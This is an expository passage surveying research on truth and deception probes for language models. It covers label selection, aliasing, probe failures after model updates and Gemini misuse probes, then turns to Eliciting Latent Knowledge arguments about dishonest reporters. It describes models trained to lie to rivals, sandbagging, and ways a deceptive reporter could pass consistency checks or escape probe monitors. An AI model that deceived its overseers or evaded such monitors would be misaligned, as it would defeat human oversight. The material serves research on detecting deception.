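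Negation is a good worked case, because researchers have been through the whole loop. *Truth is Universal* traced the early probes' failures to a direction that reverses in negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses a compact set of examples that separates this direction from the general truth direction, with each fact written in four forms:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
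| Plain | Paris is in France | Paris is in Japan |
| Negated | Paris is not in Japan | Paris is not in France |

For plain statements, subtracting the average activation of the false ones from that of the true ones gives a direction, t_A. The same subtraction for negated statements gives t_N. If g is the general direction and p is the one that reverses, as before, then t_A is 2(g + p) and t_N is 2(g − p). Their sum, 4g, is the repaired probe, and their difference, 4p, is the feature that made the old probe fail. If the old probe had tracked only truth, the difference would have been zero.

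If a builder knows how a change to a statement affects its truth, they can turn old labelled examples into new ones without labelling them by hand. For example, negating a statement reverses its label, while rewriting it in another style or language keeps the label the same.

### Checking that labels are what the probe lacks

New labels can't repair every failure. A quick way to check whether they would help is to train a fresh probe on some labelled examples from the new setting and test it on others. If the fresh probe also fails, the activations at that layer may not contain the information in a form a linear probe can read. If the old probe ranks the new examples well but its threshold is wrong, only the threshold needs to change.

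The model may also have changed since the builder trained the probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related properties, such as whether a prompt is harmful, and kept the probes fixed while updating the two models. Storing the models' weights less precisely lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning the models did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the fine-tuning method.

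Retrained probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present in a slightly different direction. Duan found an easier repair that needs no new labels. It runs the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models and fits a map between their activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. None of the four probes was a belief probe, but the method is easy enough to try first on one.

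### Why random labels help little

Suppose a probe follows popular belief instead of truth, and the two agree on 98% of the statements in the new setting. One label on a statement where they disagree is enough to tell them apart. But if the builder labels 100 random statements, only two on average will be of this kind, and there is a 13% chance that none will. In general, a feature that disagrees with truth on a share d of the statements will match the labels on all n randomly chosen statements with probability (1 − d)^n.

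Active learning is a standard machine learning method for choosing which examples to label. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as labelling the examples a model is most uncertain about. This works less well for a probe that has learned the wrong feature, because the probe may be confident where it is wrong. In the earlier invented example, the probe with weights (2, 2) followed political leaning on hard questions. It gave the two hard statements it got wrong scores of 4 and −4, the same as the two easy statements it got right, so the builder could not have used its confidence to choose which of these to label.

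Comparing the probe with a second one would have shown which statements to label. The probes with weights (2, 2) and (2, 0) agree on four of the six statements and disagree on the true right-wing statement and the false left-wing one. Labelling either of those two would show which probe to keep. More generally, a builder can train several candidate probes that all fit the existing labels, run them on a large unlabelled collection, and label the statements where the probes disagree. The candidates can come from different layers, training methods or subsets of the data.

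Choosing statements on which the candidate probes disagree cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make. It also makes the labelled data unrepresentative, an effect of active learning that the taxonomy stresses. A probe's accuracy on these statements is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary ones, so the builder still needs a random sample to measure performance and set the threshold.

### How many labels are enough

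If exactly one of K candidate features is truth, and the builder can always find an example that splits the remaining candidates evenly, each correct label removes half of them. The number of labels needed is then

n = log₂ K

If each label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels are enough to reduce 1,024 candidates to one. A label removes no candidates when they all agree on the example, and usually removes only one when a single candidate disagrees with the rest.

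By the earlier estimate, a builder would need about 20 random labels to choose among 256 candidates, each of which could have either sign. Choosing examples that split the remaining candidates evenly would reduce this to nine. The saving is much larger for features that closely resemble truth. A builder would need about 150 random labels to have a 95% chance of ruling out a feature that agrees with truth on 98% of statements.

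One wrong label is enough to remove truth from the list. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among ten is 40%. If labellers make their mistakes independently, having three people label each example and taking the majority lowers this to 7%, but requires 30 labels instead of ten. The argument also assumes that the builder has a list that includes truth. Researchers disagree about how many truth-like features a model represents, and a probe trained in the ordinary way can mix features instead of choosing one, so ten labels would not be enough to train it from scratch.

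Experiments with very few labels are fairly encouraging. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest replies using one to ten examples of each. Including many ordinary emails or honest replies in the training data, rather than equally few, raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 examples of spam or dishonesty, the gain almost disappeared.

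This suits a builder who has caught a model in only a few lies but has thousands of honest replies. The ordinary examples probably help by ruling out the many directions that separate a few lies from a few honest replies by chance. They helped less with transfer. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages, adding ordinary examples raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 0.031.

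### When two features share every label

In the worst case for random labelling, the wrong feature agrees with truth on every example in the training setting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies this problem, called aliasing, with a game. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret value | Prescribed answer |
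|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ally prompts to detect the secret value, and another on the same prompts to detect the prescribed answer. The labels are identical, so the training is the same calculation and produces the same probe. On rival prompts the two sets of labels are opposites, and swapping the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. For any probe trained only on ally prompts, its scores on rival prompts therefore satisfy

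AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

If the probe scores 0.1 against labels for the truth, it scores 0.9 against labels for the prescribed answer. A researcher who calculated only the first score might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing the game until it gave rivals the wrong value every time. In the final layer, the probe trained on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt, with the secret value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. The secret value was therefore still linearly decodable, but the first probe had learned to detect something other than that value.

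The second probe is not the first with its sign reversed, because that would get the ally prompts wrong. It also can't be combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's identity, because the secret value equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, which no weighted sum of answer and identity can express.

Only rival prompts labeled with the true value remove the ambiguity, so adding more ally prompts would not have helped. The game contains a second case of aliasing. If the model replies with the digit itself, the prescribed answer always matches the symbol the model is about to write. Jayabahu separated the answer from the symbol by giving each prompt its own code, such as L for 0 and K for 1.

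The second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, and the study did not compare probes trained on equal numbers, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may have detected a stored copy of it rather than something the model inferred. In a version where Gemma had to infer the value by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of prompt was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, although Gemma gave rivals the wrong value only some of the time in this version.

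The rewarded Gemma model shows little sign of using the direction the second probe found. Pushing the activations along that direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. So by Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the experiment is better evidence of stored information than of a belief.

When features are aliased, the training data don't determine which one a probe will follow. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, he compared a probe trained on that wording with a probe trained on another. Both were perfect on held-out ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. A few labelled rival prompts would have been enough to choose between them. The example also matters for the loop's final step, because retraining for each wording gave scores between 0.080 and 1.000, while one fixed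 probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A builder who compares settings should include a fixed probe, since otherwise a change in the probe can look like a change in the model.

### Changing the style of the answers

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a repair of this kind on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar trained the probes on answers to factual questions, half of them written under an instruction to answer falsely. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on similar answers. Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as pirate, sarcastic or formal academic. The average AUROC fell to 0.652 in the smallest model, 0.759 and 0.609 in the next two, and 0.485 in the largest, which is no better than guessing.

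For the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, Kumar retrained the probes with added examples in four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Their average AUROC was 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger one. Kumar concludes in the preprint that probes had seemed to get worse in larger models only because their training data was too narrow. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the superficial cues a narrowly trained probe relies on.

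The two experiments differ in more than the training data, however. In the largest model, Kumar chose a new layer for the second one, and this appears to have mattered more than the new examples. The table gives the average AUROC on the four styles that were never used for training:

| Probe | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no style examples | 0.778 | 0.485 |
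| Second experiment, no style examples | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, with style examples | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The decline with size was already gone in the second row, where the probe had not been trained on any style examples. Training on them added about 0.06 in each model, a real improvement but much less than the rise from 0.485 suggests. A fairer conclusion is that labels from a new setting can help both to train the probe and to choose the layer. Kumar did not repeat the test on the other two sizes.

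These probes were also probably detecting the instruction to deceive rather than falsehood. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had ignored the instruction and answered correctly, yet the probes scored these examples just like the real falsehoods. The style examples did not separate falsehood from the instruction, because they came with the same two kinds of instruction. Correct answers given under an instruction to lie would separate the two, if the builder labelled those answers as true. The preprint already contains hundreds of such answers, but labels them deceptive.

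### Selecting part of the activations

A builder with few new labels can use them to choose which parts of the activations the probe uses, and train the probe's weights on the old labels. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They found the first 100 principal components of the activations and, starting with none, repeatedly added the component that most improved the probe on labelled examples from a new setting. They trained the weights only on role-played conversations.

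The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. The table shows the AUROCs in two of the settings, insider trading and sandbagging (where a model hides what it can do).

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with new labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
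| Trained on the new setting itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The role-play data therefore contained nearly everything needed to build a good probe for both settings, but ordinary training gave too much weight to components that worked only on role-play. Keeping the components with the largest weights did not help because those components failed to transfer.

Selecting components involves far fewer possibilities than setting thousands of weights, but there are still about 186 billion ways to choose 8 components from 100. By the counting argument, narrowing these to one would take about 37 labels, even if every label were correct and ruled out half of the remaining possibilities.

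The method in the second row of the table used no labels from the new setting. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest, described how they differed, and rated how likely that difference was to apply elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the highest rating twice. This closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Such descriptions could also help with step 2 of the loop, since they describe what a failed probe may have responded to. The results come from one model and one training dataset, and a description based on 16 examples may miss what a component responds to.

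### Labelling words instead of statements

New labels can also be more precise than the old ones. *Try training token-level probes*, an account of a brief research sprint, labels the individual tokens that make a statement false. In "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London", only "London" counts as false. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the tokens in about 100 answers, and these labels were used to train a linear probe on activations from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model.

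Labelling individual tokens could remove some kinds of aliasing. A label on a whole statement lets the probe use anything that differs between true and false statements, including their topic, length and style. The tokens within one statement share all of these, so they are much less useful for predicting which token is marked. But "London" is also a surprising word in that position, and a probe that detected surprise would fit the labels too. A builder could separate falsehood from surprise by adding statements in which the false word is the expected one, as in popular misconceptions.

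On new answers of the same type, the probe mostly highlighted the words that were factually wrong and few others. It also classified whole statements better than a probe trained on each statement's average activation, even though it learned from far fewer statements. However, the two probes had different test sets. The probe mostly did poorly in a small trial on statements in another format.

Some false statements have no token that is false when the model reads it. In "The human heart has two chambers", the word "two" becomes an error only once "chambers" follows, so a probe cannot detect the error from the activation at "two". Claude also wrote all the answers, so the probe could learn to detect false words but not Qwen's intention to write them.

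### Retraining a probe for Gemini

Published accounts of this work in commercial systems cover probes for misuse rather than belief. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that use Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This research informed the probes Google later deployed, but the paper reports experiments and does not describe retraining a probe already in use.

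The most serious failure involved long prompts. A probe trained on short prompts missed 87.88% of the attacks hidden in prompts that could run to about a million tokens. The researchers made these long prompts by inserting known harmful requests into large collections of code, so they could reuse the existing labels. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the share of missed attacks to 1.34% but raised the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts from 0% to 1.17%.

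The repair made training take 22 times the resources, because the activations for such long texts did not fit in the processors' memory. Its benefits were also narrow. The probe still missed 29% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, down from 36%, and it missed slightly more attacks disguised with known tricks for evading safeguards, 3.3% instead of 2.4%.

Kramár and colleagues found that a different probe design solved most of the problem without any long training examples. The original probe took a weighted average over all the tokens, so a short attack had little influence in a long prompt. Designs that used the highest-scoring tokens or passages avoided this, and one of them missed only 4.76% of the long attacks. So part of the failure came from how the probe combined its scores, and more labels of the original kind would not have fixed that.

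### Where the loop breaks down

A test set becomes less reliable each time a builder uses it to decide whether to keep a change, because the version that scores best probably does so partly by luck. This probably applies to the targeted probes that Natarajan and colleagues chose by their test scores. The token-level study used its test set to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, though its author thought the effect was small. Kramár and colleagues chose among 100 versions of each probe using separate data from a different source. The version that scored best on the test set often scored much higher than the one they chose, which indicates how much choosing on the test set would have inflated their results.

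The loop also begins only when somebody notices a failure, and the earlier results on silent failure show why that may not happen. Ordinary monitoring can miss failures even when labels exist. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe for harmful prompts and its threshold fixed while updating the underlying model. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases they examined, so a team that tracked only AUROC would have missed the problem. Users would complain about false alarms, but they would complain less if a probe began to miss harmful prompts.

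Labels also tend to get worse as the loop goes on, partly because of how the builder chooses examples. Suppose labellers share the popular misconceptions but are right about everything else, and 20 of 1,000 statements involve a misconception. If they label all 1,000, 2% of the labels are wrong, but if they label only the statements on which a truth probe and a popular-belief probe disagree, every label is wrong. Retraining on these labels would make the probe a better human simulator. Selecting examples by disagreement therefore works best where labellers can look up the answer rather than rely on what they already believe.

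Generating examples with a language model is cheaper, but adding too many can make a probe worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write new spam emails based on a few real ones. Adding a modest number improved the probes about as much as doubling the number of real emails, but expanding the set ten- or twentyfold made them worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were nearly identical, and the probes may have learned GPT-4o mini's style.

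Finally, new settings can appear faster than anyone can label them. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a text is long, sarcastic or part of a role-play, can occur in 1,024 combinations. The builder can avoid labelling every combination by varying all ten features at random and independently of truth, so that each disagrees with truth about half the time. But this works only for features someone has thought to vary. Some of the needed examples may also not exist. The repair in Jayabahu's game needed labelled prompts on which the model gave false answers, and people monitoring a model they have never caught deceiving anyone may have no such prompts.

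## Why the methods may break down in more capable models

As models learn things that no labeller knows, a probe that has passed every available test may fail on the questions people most want to ask.

In 2022, Burns considered this problem for "GPT-n", a hypothetical language model that knows far more than any person. He expected unsupervised methods to scale better than supervised ones, because a method without human labels has no obvious reason to fail when the model knows more than people do. But his plan depends on how the model stores its knowledge, and other researchers have disputed several steps of the plan.

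### When labels no longer separate truth from human belief

People may be unable to label a question even when they have all the relevant data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its operator readings from a laser scanner. The operator receives the same numbers as the AI system but cannot interpret them, so the system may know the shapes of nearby objects much better than the operator does. The operator then can't directly reward the system for describing those shapes correctly.

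Friedl and colleagues represent training as a diagram of causes and effects, in which the reward can depend only on things the developers observe. They prove that no strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. When the evaluator is right, an agent that gives whatever answer it expects the evaluator to accept earns the same reward as an honest one.

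The theorem addresses whether such training is certain to produce an honest agent, not how often it would. It also doesn't cover strategies that use more than behaviour. Probes may therefore avoid the problem because they read activations, but reading activations is not enough by itself, since a direction for human belief may fit the labels as well as a direction for truth.

Labelling errors can make the human simulator score higher than the direct translator when the two would otherwise score equally, because the simulator reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and using AI critics to point out how that person might be mistaken. They estimate that if a reporter needs 10,000 training examples, the error rate should be well below 1 in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 labels would have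 a 63% chance of containing at least one error.

### Penalties that might favour the honest reporter

If both reporters fit the labels perfectly, something else has to decide between them. Christiano and colleagues examine penalties that a developer could add to the training loss:

total loss = errors on labelled questions + λ · penalty

When neither reporter makes errors, training should favour the one with the lower penalty. For each penalty it considers, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* looks for a situation in which training would still favour the human simulator.

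A penalty on complexity may favor a direct translator over a human simulator only while the predictor is fairly simple. The translator starts with an advantage because it only has to locate human concepts in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the translator must become more complex as the predictor becomes more detailed. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, the translator needs a rule that turns their positions into an answer about how many people are in a room. The human simulator stays the same size, so it may eventually be simpler than the translator.

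Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. They imagine people who see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid and think in terms of moving objects. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the patterns. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes less space relative to the patterns as the objects get larger.

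Penalising slow reporters runs into a similar problem. The direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, but in a very large predictor, finding and combining the relevant results may take longer than simulating a person. Christiano and colleagues did not rule out a training set that would give the direct translator a lasting speed advantage. Its questions would have to be very hard for a human simulator to answer but easy for a reporter that could look up what had happened.

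Another penalty discourages the reporter from relying on late results in the predictor's computation, much like choosing an early layer for a probe. The predictor presumably computes the diamond's location before it computes what the camera will show, so a reporter that relies on early results should find the truth more easily than what people will believe. This can fail if a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody could notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber might still take it. A reporter trained to answer as early as possible could answer "safe" at that point.

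Real probes can also go wrong in early layers, although for a different reason. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes on layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on plain statements but got negated ones backwards. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best. A builder who used that rule and tested only plain statements would probably choose one of the layers that get negation backwards.

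### How a dishonest reporter could pass consistency checks

Consistency checks can compare a reporter's answers across many situations. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance that someone tampers with its camera so that the diamond still appears safe. Some plans include a harmless-looking step, X, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that X can corrupt nearby memory, and gives tampering a 49% chance after X. People don't understand X's effect, so they still put the chance at 1%.

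After X, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe about half of the time. The human simulator has to explain these videos as a person would. A person considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator attributes half of these videos to each.

| After step X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Chance that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
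| Chance of both | 0.5% | Under 1% |
| Chance of both if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator's answers almost never report tampering and safety together, although nothing in the vault connects the two. A penalty on such correlations would favour the direct translator.

A more elaborate dishonest reporter could hide the pattern. It would start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to cancel them. Choosing the right adjustments requires information about where human expectations are wrong, and getting that information seems to require running the full predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues propose that the reporter could use a smaller intermediate model instead. Suppose the human model of the world has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N. If the compute needed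 for a run is proportional to model size, one run of the predictor would take 500,000 times as much compute as a million runs of the intermediate model.

A reader discussing this counterexample objected that the intermediate model would lack much of the predictor's knowledge. The intermediate model might cover attacks that corrupt memory but not some more exotic attack. The dishonest reporter would then fail the checks on plans that use the exotic attack, while the honest one would pass.

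The reply was that the dishonest reporter can afford to lose a little on consistency if it gains more on simplicity or speed. Let K be a reporter's consistency penalty and S its penalty for complexity and slowness, with weights a and b. The honest reporter wins when

a(K_dishonest − K_honest) > b(S_honest − S_dishonest)

For example, suppose the dishonest reporter's consistency penalty is 0.05 higher than the honest reporter's, but its penalty for complexity and slowness is 0.20 lower. With equal weights, the dishonest reporter's total penalty is 0.15 lower. The honest reporter has the lower total only if a, the weight on the consistency penalty, is more than four times b, the weight on the penalty for complexity and slowness.

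Giving consistency a very large weight *a*, or comparing reporters on consistency first and using simplicity only to break ties, works if the honest reporter has the lowest consistency penalty. But people are wrong about some correlations, and an honest reporter that describes those correctly will look inconsistent to them. If the dishonest reporter matches human expectations better, the left side of the inequality is negative, and raising *a* increases the dishonest reporter's advantage.

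The two sides also disagreed about how many human errors the intermediate model would miss. The reader expected a model of size 2N to correct only a small fraction. The reply was that the errors large enough for people to notice the resulting correlations are probably also the easiest for a modest model to find. Neither side had a way to measure this. Both took seriously a check that would always give the honest reporter the lowest expected penalty. The person defending the counterexample was no longer sure it would work against such a check, but suspected it could be extended.

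### What the counterexamples mean for a linear probe

These arguments concern reporters that can carry out long computations of their own. A linear probe cannot do this, so it can only reuse the model's representation of human belief. Christiano and colleagues discuss such reuse but treat it as secondary, because a more powerful reporter could still simulate people by itself if reuse were prevented.

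If truth and human belief each have their own direction, linear probes that read them have the same number of weights and run equally fast, so simplicity favours neither the honest probe nor the human simulator. But if truth takes a complicated function to decode while human belief remains a single direction, a linear probe could detect only human belief, not truth.

Christiano and colleagues do not claim that such situations are likely, and they call their example of a predictor that reasons in terms of low-level physics "not particularly realistic".

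A probe may not stay honest even if it is first trained on a weak model, where people can check it thoroughly, and then updated in small steps as the model grows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which gives counterexamples to the main ideas among 197 proposals, considers a version of this plan. The plan assumes that a small change to an honest reporter will always be easier than a switch to a human simulator. But a model may acquire a completely new way of predicting the world and at first use it only slightly. An honest reporter would need a whole new translation for it. If that translation is more complex than simulating a person, training could add a human simulator for the new part, and the resulting reporter would be honest about only some of the model's knowledge.

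Better labellers might not solve the problem. Some proposals would train a reporter on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The reporter could instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat more careful than any in the series, who would still miss some kinds of tampering.

### Knowledge that is not linked to sentences

A probe for statements works only if the model evaluates whether a statement is true while reading it. Burns illustrated how this could fail with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess better than any person. MuZero has concepts that no human player has, but they aren't connected to language, so a probe can't read whether MuZero considers a sentence about Go true. A future GPT-n might similarly understand something and use it to make predictions without computing whether an English sentence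 about it is true.

Burns made two claims in reply. The first concerns a prompt that contains many questions beyond human knowledge, each followed by its correct answer. If GPT-n knows such answers in any reasonable sense, it should predict that a correct answer will also follow the next question, and supply it. The second claim is that a model that does this must represent whether statements are true, because their truth helps it predict the text that comes next. Language models represent the sentiment of a review for the same reason.

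Nobody could write the prompt in the first claim, because it would require answers that people do not have. Burns used it only to argue that the model would have the ability. For practical use, he suggested a prompt that leads the model to assign some probability to the text having a truthful author who knows more than any human. He also thought it would be much easier to make a model consider whether a statement is true than to make it say so, and a probe requires only that the model consider it.

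A reader who accepted both claims, at least on some meaning of "represent", still doubted the conclusion, because the model might represent the truth in a form that is hard to decode. For a probe, the important question is whether reporting the truth is simpler than giving whatever answer minimises the training loss. The reader gave better than even odds that it would be simpler for models somewhat beyond human level. Burns put the probability at 75% to 80%, but most of that relied on researchers being able to prompt or modify the model to make reporting the truth simpler.

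Another reader asked whether a text predictor gains anything from tracking truth rather than what the most reliable writers would say. Where those writers are wrong, what they would say predicts the next word better than the truth does. Burns agreed that this was probably right by default in many settings. Ravfogel and colleagues attributed truth directions to the tendency of true statements to appear near other true ones. Their explanation has the same limitation, because human writing contains few true statements about things that no human knows.

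Wen and colleagues' test with blog posts is some evidence for Burns's side. A model trained without correct labels was better than people at telling whether a man or a woman had written a post, so it had connected knowledge that its human judges lacked to the words "True" and "False". But "man" and "woman" are ordinary concepts that appear throughout its training text, so the result is weaker evidence about concepts for which people have no words. Wen and colleagues also did not use a probe.

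Christiano and colleagues worry most about this last kind of knowledge. They think language models may do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation in human terms, and that this may become more common as models surpass people. In such cases, the model may have no simple feature that corresponds to the sentence a person wants to check.

### How many features look like truth

Even if GPT-n does represent truth, a consistency method may find something else that passes the same checks. Burns based his plan for avoiding this on four hypotheses:

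1. GPT-n consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them, for example by searching repeatedly for consistent features that are uncorrelated with those already found.
3. One of them is what the model takes to be true.
4. Researchers can pick out that one without human labels.

Burns argued for the first hypothesis by considering what helps a model predict text. Representing whether a statement is true, and whether people would believe it, may often help. Representing Bill Gates's opinion of it rarely helps unless the text mentions him. Burns expected to need only one to three further bits, enough to choose among at most eight candidates. He thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would make little difference to the plan.

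Fabien Roger replied with an example that has exponentially many truth-like features. Suppose that activations have d entries and that each of d unrelated facts has its own entry. A statement of the fact sets that entry to 1, its negation sets it to −1, and all other entries are 0. Any direction whose entries are each 1 or −1 then gives every statement a score of 1 or −1 and its negation the opposite score, so the direction is perfectly consistent. There are 2^d such directions, because each entry has two possible values.

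With d = 3, statements A, B and C have activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Ignoring the centring step, the eight directions give these verdicts:

| Direction | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | True | True | True |
| (1, 1, −1) | True | True | False |
| (1, −1, 1) | True | False | True |
| (1, −1, −1) | True | False | False |
| (−1, 1, 1) | False | True | True |
| (−1, 1, −1) | False | True | False |
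| (−1, −1, 1) | False | False | True |
| (−1, −1, −1) | False | False | False |

If a probe multiplies any of these eight directions by 5, it gives every statement a probability of either 0.993 or 0.007, and its CCS loss is about 0.00004. Because the loss is the same for all eight, CCS can't identify the correct one. Labels help only with the statements that have them. For example, if people know that A and B are true, the first two directions both fit those labels but disagree about C.

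Stricter logical checks rule out some directions, but not enough to identify the correct one. If C is the statement "A and B", only four of the eight directions are logically consistent. Those four correspond to the four ways of labelling A and B as true or false, so the checks still leave one bit undetermined for each independent statement.

Another participant argued that a model can't have that many features, because it has to store them in its parameters. The number of parameters in a layer grows roughly with d², and the best number of layers grows with log d, so the number of features can grow no faster than d² log d. With d = 4,096 activations per token and logarithms to base 2, that formula gives about 200 million, far less than 2^4096, which has 1,234 digits.

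Roger answered that he was using "feature" differently, to mean any direction with a low CCS loss, whether or not the model computes it as a separate quantity. A model that stores d facts separately has 2^d such directions without storing any of the combinations, so the two counts are compatible. Roger's count matters more for CCS, which searches among directions and can't distinguish a feature that the model computes from a mixture of several. He conceded that CCS might improve if it were restricted to the model's actual features, but he did not know how to define them.

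Roger also thought it unlikely that a real model gives each fact its own entry. He expected it to store related facts in groups, such as the claims that Democrats believe and Republicans do not, and to represent truth by combining these groups. With 300 independent groups there would be 2^300 combinations, so choosing one would take 300 bits instead of Burns's ten. Three hundred labels is not many, but each group would need at least one, including any groups that people know nothing about.

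The experimental evidence lies somewhere between the two positions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found both general and specialised truth directions, which makes a short list of candidates less likely. It did not show that the number of candidates is exponential, and none of the domains it tested involved questions that people cannot answer.

### Flagging anything that a consistent view calls bad

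Roger proposed a way to use such features without identifying the true one. The user starts with some inputs that are obviously good. For each new input, the method searches for the most consistent probe that puts it in the opposite class from the good inputs. If that probe is consistent enough, the method flags the new input as bad.

| What the model represents | What a simulated human would believe | Result |
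|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Not flagged, if no other consistent view calls it bad |
| Bad | Good | Flagged |
| Good | Bad | Flagged, a false alarm |
| Bad | Bad | Flagged |

The second row is the faked video of the diamond, which a probe that follows the human simulator would miss. In theory, the method has no false negatives as long as the model's own view is among the consistent views. Roger thought its false positives would be acceptable in many applications.

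But in Roger's example with 2^d directions, the method would flag every new input. If A and B are known to be good and C is new, the direction (1, 1, −1) fits both known inputs, is perfectly consistent and classifies C as bad. Roger recognised that the method needs some measure of simplicity or salience to exclude uninteresting views without excluding the truth. It therefore works best if Burns's first hypothesis is roughly correct, although nobody needs to know which view is the model's own.

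Christiano and colleagues similarly advise training many different reporters and treating an action as a problem if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that works in training and then fails is most likely to fail by behaving like a human simulator, so an alarming answer that a person would not have given deserves attention even if only a minority of reporters give it. They warn that this argument fails if developers train any reporter specifically to give alarming answers or to differ from the others. Requiring the reporters to agree would be worse. The Alignment Research Center rejected that proposal because it helps only if some of the reporters are already honest, and a majority of human simulators would confirm each other.

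### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns's fourth hypothesis requires a way to identify the model's belief without labels. In the simplest case, only two candidate features remain, one for what the model believes and one for what a human would say, so one bit of information is enough to choose between them. Burns proposed comparing them on questions that are too hard for people but not for the model. The feature for human opinion should give probabilities close to 50% on these questions, while the feature for the model's belief should give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. For example, if one probe gives three such questions 0.52, 0.46 and 0.50, and the other gives them 0.97, 0.04 and 0.91, the second would be the probe for the model's belief.

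A reader objected that people are often confident when they are wrong. When people think they have seen all the relevant information, as with the faked video of the diamond, a feature that represents human opinion will also indicate high confidence. Burns replied that researchers can restrict the test to questions on which they know people have no real opinion. The reader agreed that this might work. Once the test has identified the right feature, people could use that feature on the faked video too.

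The answer deals with confident human error, but the test also needs the probes' scores to reflect uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues tried unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on maths and political claims, and none of them reliably gave confident scores only to the maths. A probe for human opinion might likewise give confident scores on questions where people have no opinion, because it responds to some other feature there. The test could not then separate the two candidates, or could even lead us to choose the wrong one.

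The test also assumes only two candidates. GPT-n might also represent what a leading expert would conclude after years of study, and this feature could give confident answers to questions on which ordinary people have no opinion. It would pass the test but still be wrong wherever the expert would be wrong. To exclude it, researchers would need questions on which even that expert would be unsure.

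Burns also considered another candidate: what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system could know as much as GPT-n, so both features would be confident on hard questions. He suggested that to lie deliberately, a system has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, the activations behind its answers should be better than those behind the honest answers at predicting where the two features disagree. He presented this as a rough sketch, and it would not work on a simulated system that gives false answers without representing them as lies.

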